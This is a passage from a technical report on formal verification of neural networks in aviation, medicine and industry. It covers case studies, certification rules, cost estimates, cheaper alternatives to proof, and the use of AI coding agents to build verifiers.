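The smaller network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and its output is the probability that the two will collide. If the probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft breaks off the landing and makes another approach. The network has two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs and ends in a sigmoid. Venus does not support sigmoids, so the team left it out, as one can with tanh, and compared the sigmoid's input with ln 3 (about 1.1), where its output would reach 0.75.

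The trial used 100 situations from Boeing's simulator, all of which the network had classified correctly. For the 50 safe ones, Venus proved that the network raises no false alarm at any radius up to 1.5, the largest tested. For the 50 that ended in a collision, it proved that the network still gives a warning under every permitted change in 48 cases at a radius of 0.05 and in 45 cases at 1.5. Queries took less than half a second on average.

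The network may be right to drop these warnings. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that a large enough change to the input turns a collision course into a safe one, in which case the property is wrong, as with Property 2 of ACAS Xu. When they varied one input at a time, by up to 1, changing the other vehicle's speed removed three of 50 warnings, possibly because a slower vehicle would arrive too late to collide. Changing each of the other inputs removed one.

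The larger network looks for obstacles in camera images. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, and it should report anything else, such as another aircraft, as unknown. It has about 100,000 neurons and 195,075 inputs, and at first Venus ran out of memory or time before it had even written down the problem. The team fixed this with a new encoding that exploits the sparse connections in convolutional layers. They then checked 20 correctly classified images, allowing two hours for each:

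| Radius | Proved robust (average time) | Counterexample found (average time) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (2,500 s) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 (2,720 s) | 2 (4,850 s) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (4,200 s) | 10 |

The 20 proofs at the smallest radius have very little practical value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step on the 256-level scale, and 0.001 is about a quarter. Neither radius therefore includes any standard 8-bit image other than the original. The classifier also has an overall error rate of 30%, so sensitivity to tiny changes is hardly its main weakness.

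Kouvaros and colleagues point out that Venus is complete, so it would resolve the remaining images given enough time, though that could take years.

The results are also five years old. Venus ran on a ten-core processor and took more than an hour, on average, to find each counterexample, whereas attacks now often take seconds. Boeing's classifier would probably be easier to verify today, given α,β-CROWN's proofs for VGG-16. There is no direct comparison, however, because the classifier is not among the competition's benchmarks.

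A later trial used properties with a clearer meaning. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, applied Marabou to a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. An engineer can act on that finding at once, but with a counterexample to local robustness they must first decide whether the change in the input matters.

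### Estimating the remaining life of a bearing

Collins also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. Their joint project, ForMuLA, tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a wrong answer does not immediately endanger a flight.

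Ladner and colleagues describe three networks for this task that Collins contributed to the competition. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from several consecutive moments. All three consist of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. The properties are of three kinds:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within set limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
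- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. Stronger vibration, for instance, should not lengthen the estimated life.
- If-then: when the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The ForMuLA project verified stability, robustness and monotonicity, and assessed how well the tools scale. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project's April 2023 report concluded that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's certification objectives, but that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development.

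In 2026, seven of the ten tools that entered settled all 62 instances on these networks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, under time limits that averaged just under six minutes. One of the seven was nnenum, which runs without a graphics processor and came only eleventh overall. CORA found all 45 proofs but none of the counterexamples.

This is the best evidence that verifiers are not too narrow for industry. The networks come from a manufacturer, the tools are general ones, and several of them agree on every answer. But the robustness properties let at most 16 of the 400 readings change, so proving them does not cover real conditions, where all the sensors are slightly noisy at the same time. The 17 violations also need interpretation, because it may be correct for a network's estimate to change when several readings change by 40%.

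Collins's other benchmark, the network with about 1.2 million inputs, is less informative. Every answer so far is a counterexample, which shows that attacks work at this size but not whether proofs do. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists two tools that found all six counterexamples in 13 to 15 seconds each, whereas the 2026 rules allowed an average of an hour.

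### A network with a fallback

An undecided property matters less if the system can work without the network. Airbus and PyRAT's developers at CEA applied this idea to ACAS Xu. According to Lemesle and colleagues, the resulting hybrid system uses the networks only where PyRAT has verified them.

The lookup table that the networks imitate supplies the specification. It defines acceptable advice for every encounter, so the property to prove is

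for all x, N(x) ⊆ LUT(x),

which means that the network's advice is always among the advisories that the table allows. PyRAT splits the space of encounters into boxes and tries to prove this for each one. Where it succeeds, the network can replace the table. Elsewhere the system needs a conventional fallback, and the table itself is the obvious candidate.

With this design, a failed proof increases the memory the system needs but doesn't make it less safe. If PyRAT verified 95% of the space and the table's entries were spread evenly, the system would have to keep about 100 megabytes of a 2-gigabyte table. A faster verifier or a longer run would reduce that further, so the developers could stop once the remaining table fits the aircraft's hardware.

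The networks in the Airbus system are quantised to 8 bits, and PyRAT needed a new abstraction to handle the conversion of floating-point values to whole numbers. Some operations still use floating-point arithmetic, and PyRAT accounts for their rounding errors. Its proofs therefore come closer than most to covering the deployed program. Airbus used the results to present a certification approach based on ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning.

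A system can also choose between a network and a fallback during flight. Cofer describes a collision avoidance demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder, in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route. A separate software monitor predicted where both routes would lead and selected one. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. In this design, the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup planner, and the network may need no proof. But the monitor must recognise bad output in time, which is easier for a flight path than for a misread camera image.

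### Mooring lines and industrial images

PyRAT's developers also worked with Technip Energies, an engineering company, on a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. The network has seven inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons. The four properties specify its behavior over wide input ranges, so 60% to 100% of the ReLUs are unstable.

Without splitting, PyRAT could prove none of the four properties. Input splitting let it prove all four in 95 seconds, although one property took 10,113 analyses. Using its hybrid zonotopes, PyRAT took six seconds. A method that relies on bounds alone can therefore fail on a network of only 75 neurons, but a complete search still finishes quickly at this size.

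The French research programme Confiance.ai applied PyRAT to a much larger task. According to Lemesle and colleagues, an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the size VGG-16 takes, can count as small for the image classifiers that the programme's industrial partners brought. CEA had to move the computation to graphics processors and reduce PyRAT's memory use.

The teams also used certified training. The resulting models classified 95% of images of this size correctly, and PyRAT proved local robustness for more than 90% of the test set.

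This is far better than Kaulen's results on CIFAR-10. The industrial task may have been easier, or the radius smaller. Lemesle and colleagues say only that the perturbations were small, which makes the figure hard to judge, since Boeing's classifier was also robust on every image at a small enough radius. The result does show that image size alone does not rule out verification when developers can retrain the network.

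### A dose that stays safe indefinitely

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when too much builds up in the blood. It is an academic case study, not a product, but it documents every step from a medical requirement to a query that a verifier can answer.

The network has five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs lead to one output, the dose to give every 12 hours. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

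Closed-loop verifiers follow a system for a limited number of steps, so they cannot prove this directly. The team looked instead for a condition on a single dose. In their model of the body, a dose D on its own raises the concentration to a peak of κD, where κ depends on the patient's blood volume and on how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. If the concentration is c when the network chooses the dose f(c), it is enough to prove

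c + κ·f(c) ≤ C,

where C is the safe limit. With an absorption rate of 1 per hour, an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres, for example, κ is about 0.0155 per litre. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the current concentration is 10, the network may give no more than about 645 milligrams.

When this condition holds, the concentration is still within the limit at the next dose, so the same argument applies to every later dose. Sirman and colleagues proved this step in Rocq, a proof assistant, assuming that each dose has peaked before the next one. Marabou only had to check the inequality, which is linear in the network's output. The researchers wrote the property once in Vehicle, which generated the input for both tools.

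Vehicle cannot express the exponentials in κ, so the team supplied numbers slightly above and below them. Marabou cannot handle the strict inequality that results from negating "at most C", so they proved a slightly stronger property. They showed that the peak stays strictly below C while the concentration is under 99% of the limit, and that above 99% the network gives a dose small enough to count as zero.

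The proof rules out overdoses, but it does not show that the treatment works. A network that gave almost no drug would pass too. The team trained their network on records of 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The guarantee also holds only if the model's constants are right for each patient, and these can change during treatment. If the kidneys start to fail, the body eliminates the drug more slowly, and the drug level peaks higher after each dose than the proof assumes. The model also describes a swallowed drug, but hospitals give vancomycin by drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

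Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network, finding a suitable property and proving it take significant time. They say this makes the method less appealing for industrial applications that have no safety-critical property to verify. They consider it promising where such a property exists, as it does here, and they hope to prove the Rocq part once for a whole class of similar systems.

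### Where aviation rules stand

Standards for aviation software such as DO-178 require developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement and to show that tests exercise all of it. Cofer explains that neither helps with neural networks. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and almost any input runs all the code, so full test coverage is easy to reach but would not expose unintended behaviour or missing training data.

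European regulators have been working on a replacement since 2020. EASA published guidance for machine learning in 2021 and extended it in March 2024. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) still describes the framework as under development. Meanwhile, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing the standard that Airbus used. Cofer's 2023 outline calls it AS6983 ("aerospace standard"), but it was later named ARP6983 ("aerospace recommended practice").

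The outline has four steps: training, verification of the trained model, implementation, and verification of the implemented model on its target hardware. Formal methods matter most in verifying the trained model, where the developer has to show that it has learned no unintended behaviour. Local robustness, as verification researchers use the term, is close to what EASA calls stability, which concerns the effect of small changes to ordinary inputs. EASA reserves "robustness" for unusual or adverse inputs, such as those near the limits of the system's intended operating conditions.

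These rules accept formal methods but do not require them. EASA sets objectives and leaves the choice of tools to the applicant. ForMuLA proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some objectives, meaning one way to meet them that nobody is obliged to use. Cofer suggests different evidence for different components:

| Component | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Any network whose failure has only minor effects | Tests of the network as a black box, perhaps with details of its data and architecture |
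| Network with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, at any level of criticality | A full assurance process, with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to rule out unintended behaviour |
| Complex network, such as one for vision, in a critical role | Not yet able to meet the objectives |

Formal methods are therefore useful for a fairly narrow range of components. Dense testing is an alternative for simple networks, and formal methods do not yet make complex ones acceptable. As with ACAS Xu, a test grid quickly becomes sparse as inputs are added. With eight inputs, a million tests allow only five or six values for each, so proofs have the clearest advantage for components that have too many inputs for a grid to cover but far fewer than an image has, such as Boeing's landing assistant.

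EASA's follow-up research produced similar findings. EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a two-year project on approving machine learning. Its three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarise the findings from May 2024 in *MLEAP*. They consider formal methods suitable for showing that a trained model is stable and for determining which outputs it can reach. But tools can verify mostly local properties, except on networks with few inputs. Few tools overcome the scalability problems, and most are still academic, though a few industrial products are starting to appear.

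Galibert and colleagues still recommend proofs, but combined with statistical tests, which cover more of the input space with less certainty, and with trials of the running system. The combination makes sense for critical systems because some properties need strong guarantees that statistical tests cannot give.

In the United States, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* in July 2026. DAL A is the assurance level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The report uses Overarching Properties, an approach in which the developer argues that a system has certain general properties instead of completing a fixed list of activities. A formal proof could be part of that argument but is not required.

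### What the successful trials share

The number of inputs that vary predicts success better than the industry or the size of the network. The landing assistant, the mooring-line detector and the dosing controller have between five and eight inputs. The bearing networks have hundreds, but their robustness properties vary at most 16 of them. In all four cases the inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer could say which ranges matter. The Confiance.ai classifiers are the exception, but their developers could retrain the networks to suit the verifier.

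Most of the successes also required someone to change the tool, the network or the property. The bearing networks come closest to success with standard tools, and they contain only operations that almost every verifier supports. A company with a finished network that uses other operations will probably need a specialist, at least for the first attempt.

It also helped that the systems did not depend entirely on the proof, because Airbus can keep part of the table, an aircraft can make another approach, and ground crews can inspect a bearing. The trials produced demonstrations and a proposed route to certification, but none of these accounts describes a network that entered service on the basis of a proof.

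The accounts give much less detail about labour. Kouvaros and colleagues report solver times in seconds, but not how long it took to develop the new encoding for Venus. Lemesle and colleagues do not say how much work went into adapting PyRAT for Airbus and Confiance.ai. Staff time may matter more than solver time to a company deciding whether to attempt verification.

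## When verification stops being worth the effort

Verifying a component is worthwhile for a company only up to the effort threshold, the point where the work starts to cost more than the result is worth. This threshold differs between components. For example, a proof that lets an aircraft maker drop a large lookup table justifies far more work than a proof about a network whose errors only cause an extra inspection.

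The total cost is roughly

W + A + V × (N × t × m + L),

where V is the number of versions of the network that the team verifies, N is the number of properties, t is the average machine time per property and m is the price of machine time. The other letters stand for staff work:

| Cost | How often it arises | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the property (W) | Once, until the requirement changes | Inputs without physical meaning, such as pixels |
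| Adapting the network or the tool (A) | Once per architecture | Operations that the tool cannot bound tightly |
| Computing (N × t × m) | For every version | Unstable neurons and the number of properties |
| Interpreting the results (L) | For every version | Time-outs, and counterexamples that may not matter |

Of these, computing grows most as the network gets larger. Writing the property barely gets harder. For example, Property 3 of ACAS Xu would be worded the same for a network ten times as large.

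The need to repeat verification is easy to overlook. Companies retrain networks when they collect new data, and each retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. The team can reuse the property files and any changes to the tool, but it has to compute the proofs again. If it relied on certified training, it has to repeat that too.

Good design can shift work from the steps that must be repeated to those done only once. In the vancomycin study, the Rocq proof by Sirman and colleagues holds for any dosing function that satisfies their inequality, so a retrained network needs only a new Marabou run. But Vehicle takes in the constants for the patient's body when it compiles the property, so a patient with different constants also requires a new run.

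Some tool developers think verification stops being worth the effort quite early. The CORA team, quoted in Ladner and colleagues, says that spending several days on a single instance is often hard to justify. The team's own competition benchmark allows 30 seconds per instance.

### An estimate from Boeing's timing

Boeing's obstacle classifier gives a rough idea of what computing can cost. Venus took 2,500 seconds on average to prove robustness for one image at the smallest radius. Test sets often contain 10,000 images, and

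10,000 × 2,500 s = 25,000,000 s ≈ 6,944 hours ≈ 289 days

on one machine, for each version of the network. This extrapolates from only 20 images, at a radius too small to be useful. At the next radius, 0.001, the average was about 5,600 seconds per image, counting two hours for each time-out. Ten thousand images would then take about 651 days, and about 6,000 of them would still have no verdict.

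The proofs don't depend on each other, so 100 machines could finish the 289 days of computation in about three days. The total machine time stays the same. Assuming a ten-core machine costs 50 cents an hour, verifying one version costs about $3,500, or roughly as much as one or two weeks of an engineer's time. A team that verifies four releases a year could probably afford that, but a team that retrains every night would need 289 machines running constantly, at a cost of about $1.3 million a year.

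Few teams need all 10,000 proofs, because a random sample of 400 images is enough to estimate the share with a proof to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Running the verifier on that sample takes 278 machine-hours.

Newer tools are faster, but how much faster depends on the region. α,β-CROWN's proofs for VGG-16 took from 9 to about 1,100 seconds each, which would come to between 25 and roughly 3,060 hours for 10,000 images. In Kaulen's study of certified training, the limit of 1,000 seconds per property capped the total at 2,778 hours per network. These runs used graphics processors, which cost far more per hour, so the cost may fall less than the running time.

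Some components take very little computing to verify. The time limits for the Collins bearing networks add up to six hours, so a team could rerun those proofs overnight after each retraining, and nearly all of the cost would be staff time.

Incremental verification reuses work from earlier runs, but the method of Elsaleh and colleagues, with speedups of up to 1.9 times, does not reduce the work of verifying a retrained network. It requires the earlier and later questions to be about the same network, because a combination of neuron signs that could not lead to a counterexample under the old weights may lead to one under the new weights. The method does help a team that asks many related questions about one version.

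Elsaleh and colleagues also mention earlier work that resumes branch and bound from the final cases of a previous search. This can still work after retraining, because the final cases cover every possibility whatever the weights are. The verifier only has to compute new bounds for each case. In the network with two neurons, it would start with the three final cases and skip the two bounds that failed earlier in the search.

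A search that always splits in two has one fewer intermediate case than final cases, so skipping the intermediate ones saves at most about half the work, and only if the old splits are still sufficient for the new weights. By the Boeing estimate, the machine time for a second version would fall from 6,944 hours to about 3,500 at best.

### The argument that most components are not worth verifying

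If computing is often affordable, the case against verification has to rest mainly on the other costs and on the value of the result. It goes like this:

1. A proof is useful only if it covers the deployed network and the inputs that matter.
2. Current tools can produce such a proof for few industrial components.
3. Closing the gap costs accuracy or expert labour.
4. Regulators and customers accept cheaper evidence.

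If all of this is true, verification is impractical for most industrial components.

Verification does not generally need full coverage to be worth the effort. Airbus's hybrid system benefits from every box that PyRAT verifies, because the lookup table handles the rest. A counterexample is also useful even when a proof would have covered only part of the problem. Marabou, for example, found a case in which Boeing's avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft. Chip designers have long proved only some blocks of a design correct and tested the whole with random simulation.

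Manino and colleagues found that a mathematical network and the program that implements it rarely differ on whether an input is a counterexample, so the mismatch between them also seems manageable, at least when the supplier isn't malicious.

The demand for broader coverage is harder to dismiss for camera images, because even ten thousand local robustness proofs cover almost none of the relevant inputs.

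None of the published trials counts the components industry uses, so we don't know whether tools can handle only a few of them. Researchers tend to write about difficult or unusual networks. Small networks that read eight sensors get less attention, although factories and vehicles may contain a great many of them. If most industrial networks resemble the Collins bearing networks, tools can handle more than a few. A limit of only a few is much more plausible for vision and language networks, where even the competition's designers had to shrink or modify the models.

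Only some of the changes needed to close the gap have serious drawbacks. A team can remove a final tanh and adjust the output limits without losing any accuracy. Certified training left the Confiance.ai classifiers accurate, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy considerably, and current methods can't recover that loss however much engineering time a team spends. The need for expert labour is a weaker argument against closing the gap than lost accuracy, because one adaptation can serve every later version with the same architecture, and AI coding agents are making such labour cheaper.

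For many components, regulators accept evidence that takes less effort to produce than formal verification, but such evidence is not enough at the highest level of criticality. Aviation regulators generally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

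This objection is strongest for small networks with physical inputs, where a proof can cover a whole class of real situations, but it has little force for vision networks. Local robustness proofs don't establish a failure rate, and under Cofer's outline, no existing evidence is acceptable for complex networks in critical roles.

The argument that verification isn't worth the effort is convincing for a finished vision or language network that a company cannot retrain. For a small network with physical inputs, whether the argument holds depends mostly on how much assurance the company can get in other ways.

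### What cheaper evidence guarantees

Four alternatives offer guarantees of different kinds:

| Evidence | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | The failure rate is below p, with 95% confidence | The tests resemble real operation |
| Randomised smoothing | The label stays the same near a given input, with high confidence | The product uses the smoothed classifier |
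| Conformal prediction | A range contains the right answer at a chosen rate | New inputs resemble the calibration data |
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | No output that breaks the rule gets through | The monitor and the fallback are correct |

These methods run the network and don't need a sound bound for any layer, so they apply equally to ReLU networks, transformers and designs that no verifier supports.

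If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A team that runs 3,000 random tests without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, however large the network is.

The result of random testing is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a failure that affects every input in a rare situation. If a team drew tests uniformly from the input range of ACAS Xu, it would need about 120 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting the region of Property 3 even once. A verifier can check that region directly.

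Randomised smoothing turns the network into a different classifier. The product adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and uses the most common label. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p above one half. The label then stays the same for every image within a distance of

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

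where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance here is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, whereas the perturbation radius ε limits each pixel separately.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label. Then p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius r is about 0.62. In an image with 150,528 values, this radius allows one value to change by 0.62 or all of them by 0.0016, which is less than half a grey level. Checking 10,000 images takes ten million runs of the network, or under three hours at 1,000 runs per second.

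Most of the computation comes later, in the product. If a camera takes 30 images per second and the network processes 1,000 noisy copies of each, it has to run 30,000 times per second. The network also has to recognise noisy images reliably, which usually means training it on them and losing some accuracy.

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around an output. Suppose Collins had 999 bearings whose true remaining life was known. It could compare the network's estimates with the true values and sort the errors by size. If the 990th smallest error is 40 hours, the estimate for a new bearing has at least a 99% probability of being within 40 hours of the truth, provided the new bearing comes from the same population as the other 999.

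The 99% is also an average, so the estimates could be excellent for most bearings and nearly always wrong for one rare type. NNV's probabilistic mode applies the same idea to regions of outputs, so its guarantee is an average too.

A runtime monitor checks the network's output during operation and switches to a fallback if something is wrong. For many properties, this is a serious alternative to proof. When linear constraints define the property, as they do for ACAS Xu, the monitor can check an input and its output with a few comparisons. Neither the number of neurons nor retraining affects this check.

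With the dosing network, a pump could cap every dose at the largest amount that keeps the peak concentration within the safe limit. The capped dose satisfies the inequality behind the Rocq proof, so the same argument rules out an overdose for any network. The cap needs the same constants and blood measurement as the original proof. Verifying the network also shows that the cap will never have to reduce a dose.

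A monitor is useful only if it can trigger a safe response in time. If a collision avoidance network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" less than a second before two paths meet, something else has to decide immediately which way to turn. Where no safe response exists, the developer has to rule out the violation in advance, and a proof is worth considerably more.

Monitoring is also much harder when no simple rule identifies a bad output. For example, a numerical check can't detect that a camera network has missed a pedestrian. Developers can train a second network to flag unfamiliar images, but that network also makes mistakes, so the guarantee becomes statistical again.

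If the main network fails once in 1,000 images and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the system fails undetected once in a million images. To support the monitor's rate with 95% confidence, the team needs about 3,000 failures of the main network, which would take about three million ordinary images to collect. Deliberately creating failures is faster, but the monitor may do better or worse on them than on natural ones.

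A company can often combine these methods for less than a proof costs. A proof is most likely to be worth the effort when the network is small, a violation would be serious, no fallback can act in time, and an engineer can describe the dangerous situation in terms of the network's inputs.

### AI and the cost of expert labour

Adapting a verifier used to require months of work by specialists. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in only two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the established methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Its developers think this solver may be new.

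It reached 97% of the winner's score in the regular track and 96% in the extended one. In the regular track, it solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, a tool Bak first published years earlier and the two also helped enter.

A newcomer with the same agent might not have done as well. Bak has developed verifiers for years and helps organise the competition, so he probably knew which methods to request and which results to distrust. Coding agents are also unusually well suited to building verifiers, because past competitions provide thousands of test problems and an automatic way to measure progress.

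Companies may benefit most from using agents to add missing operations to open-source tools, convert max-pooling to ReLUs or write the property files. Each new bounding rule still needs careful testing, because one wrong inequality can produce false proofs. The accounts of industrial trials don't record staff hours, so the financial savings are hard to estimate, but the use of agents weakens any argument that assumes labour costs will stay at their 2021 level.

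AI has changed the verification of ordinary software even more. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

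These inputs can contain more than 400 times as many bytes as a VGG-16 image has values, and the proofs cover every possible combination of those bytes. A person or an AI model can write such a proof by finding a fact that stays true each time a loop runs, such as "the position never exceeds the length of the buffer", so the proof works for both short and long inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude supplied the reasoning that experts used to supply, and the Rocq proof assistant checked it.

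Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) call it infeasible to prove a neural network's properties in a proof assistant, because networks are massive and have no parts with a meaning of their own. For example, a group of weights in the middle of VGG-16 has no stated purpose that a lemma could describe. Daggitt (2026) adds that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash it, and that PyTorch has more than 3,500 types of operator, each of which would need a definition.

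Network verifiers rely on automatic search, and cheaper labour doesn't shorten the search. AI may well find better bounds or better ways to split, but the worst case remains exponential. Vibecheck has the same difficulties as the tools that people wrote, and left nearly half of Kaulen's certified training benchmark unsettled.

The requirement was also easier to obtain for the software libraries. OpenNET reports that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, into formal specifications. Nearly every program should avoid crashing, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. A feed-forward network hardly ever crashes, since it returns an output for any input of the right size, so verification has to check whether that output is acceptable. Local robustness is the closest thing to a universal requirement for these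 networks, but it is a weak requirement.

Even for software, where proofs have become easier to produce, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now specifying what the code should do and choosing the right model and assumptions. Their employer sells formal verification services and has an interest in that conclusion, but the neural network trials also support it. An agent could have translated Boeing's robustness property into a verifier's input format within minutes, but that would not have made a radius of 0.0001 relevant to what the camera sees or recovered the accuracy lost to certified training. The company would also have to pay for the computation again after each retraining.
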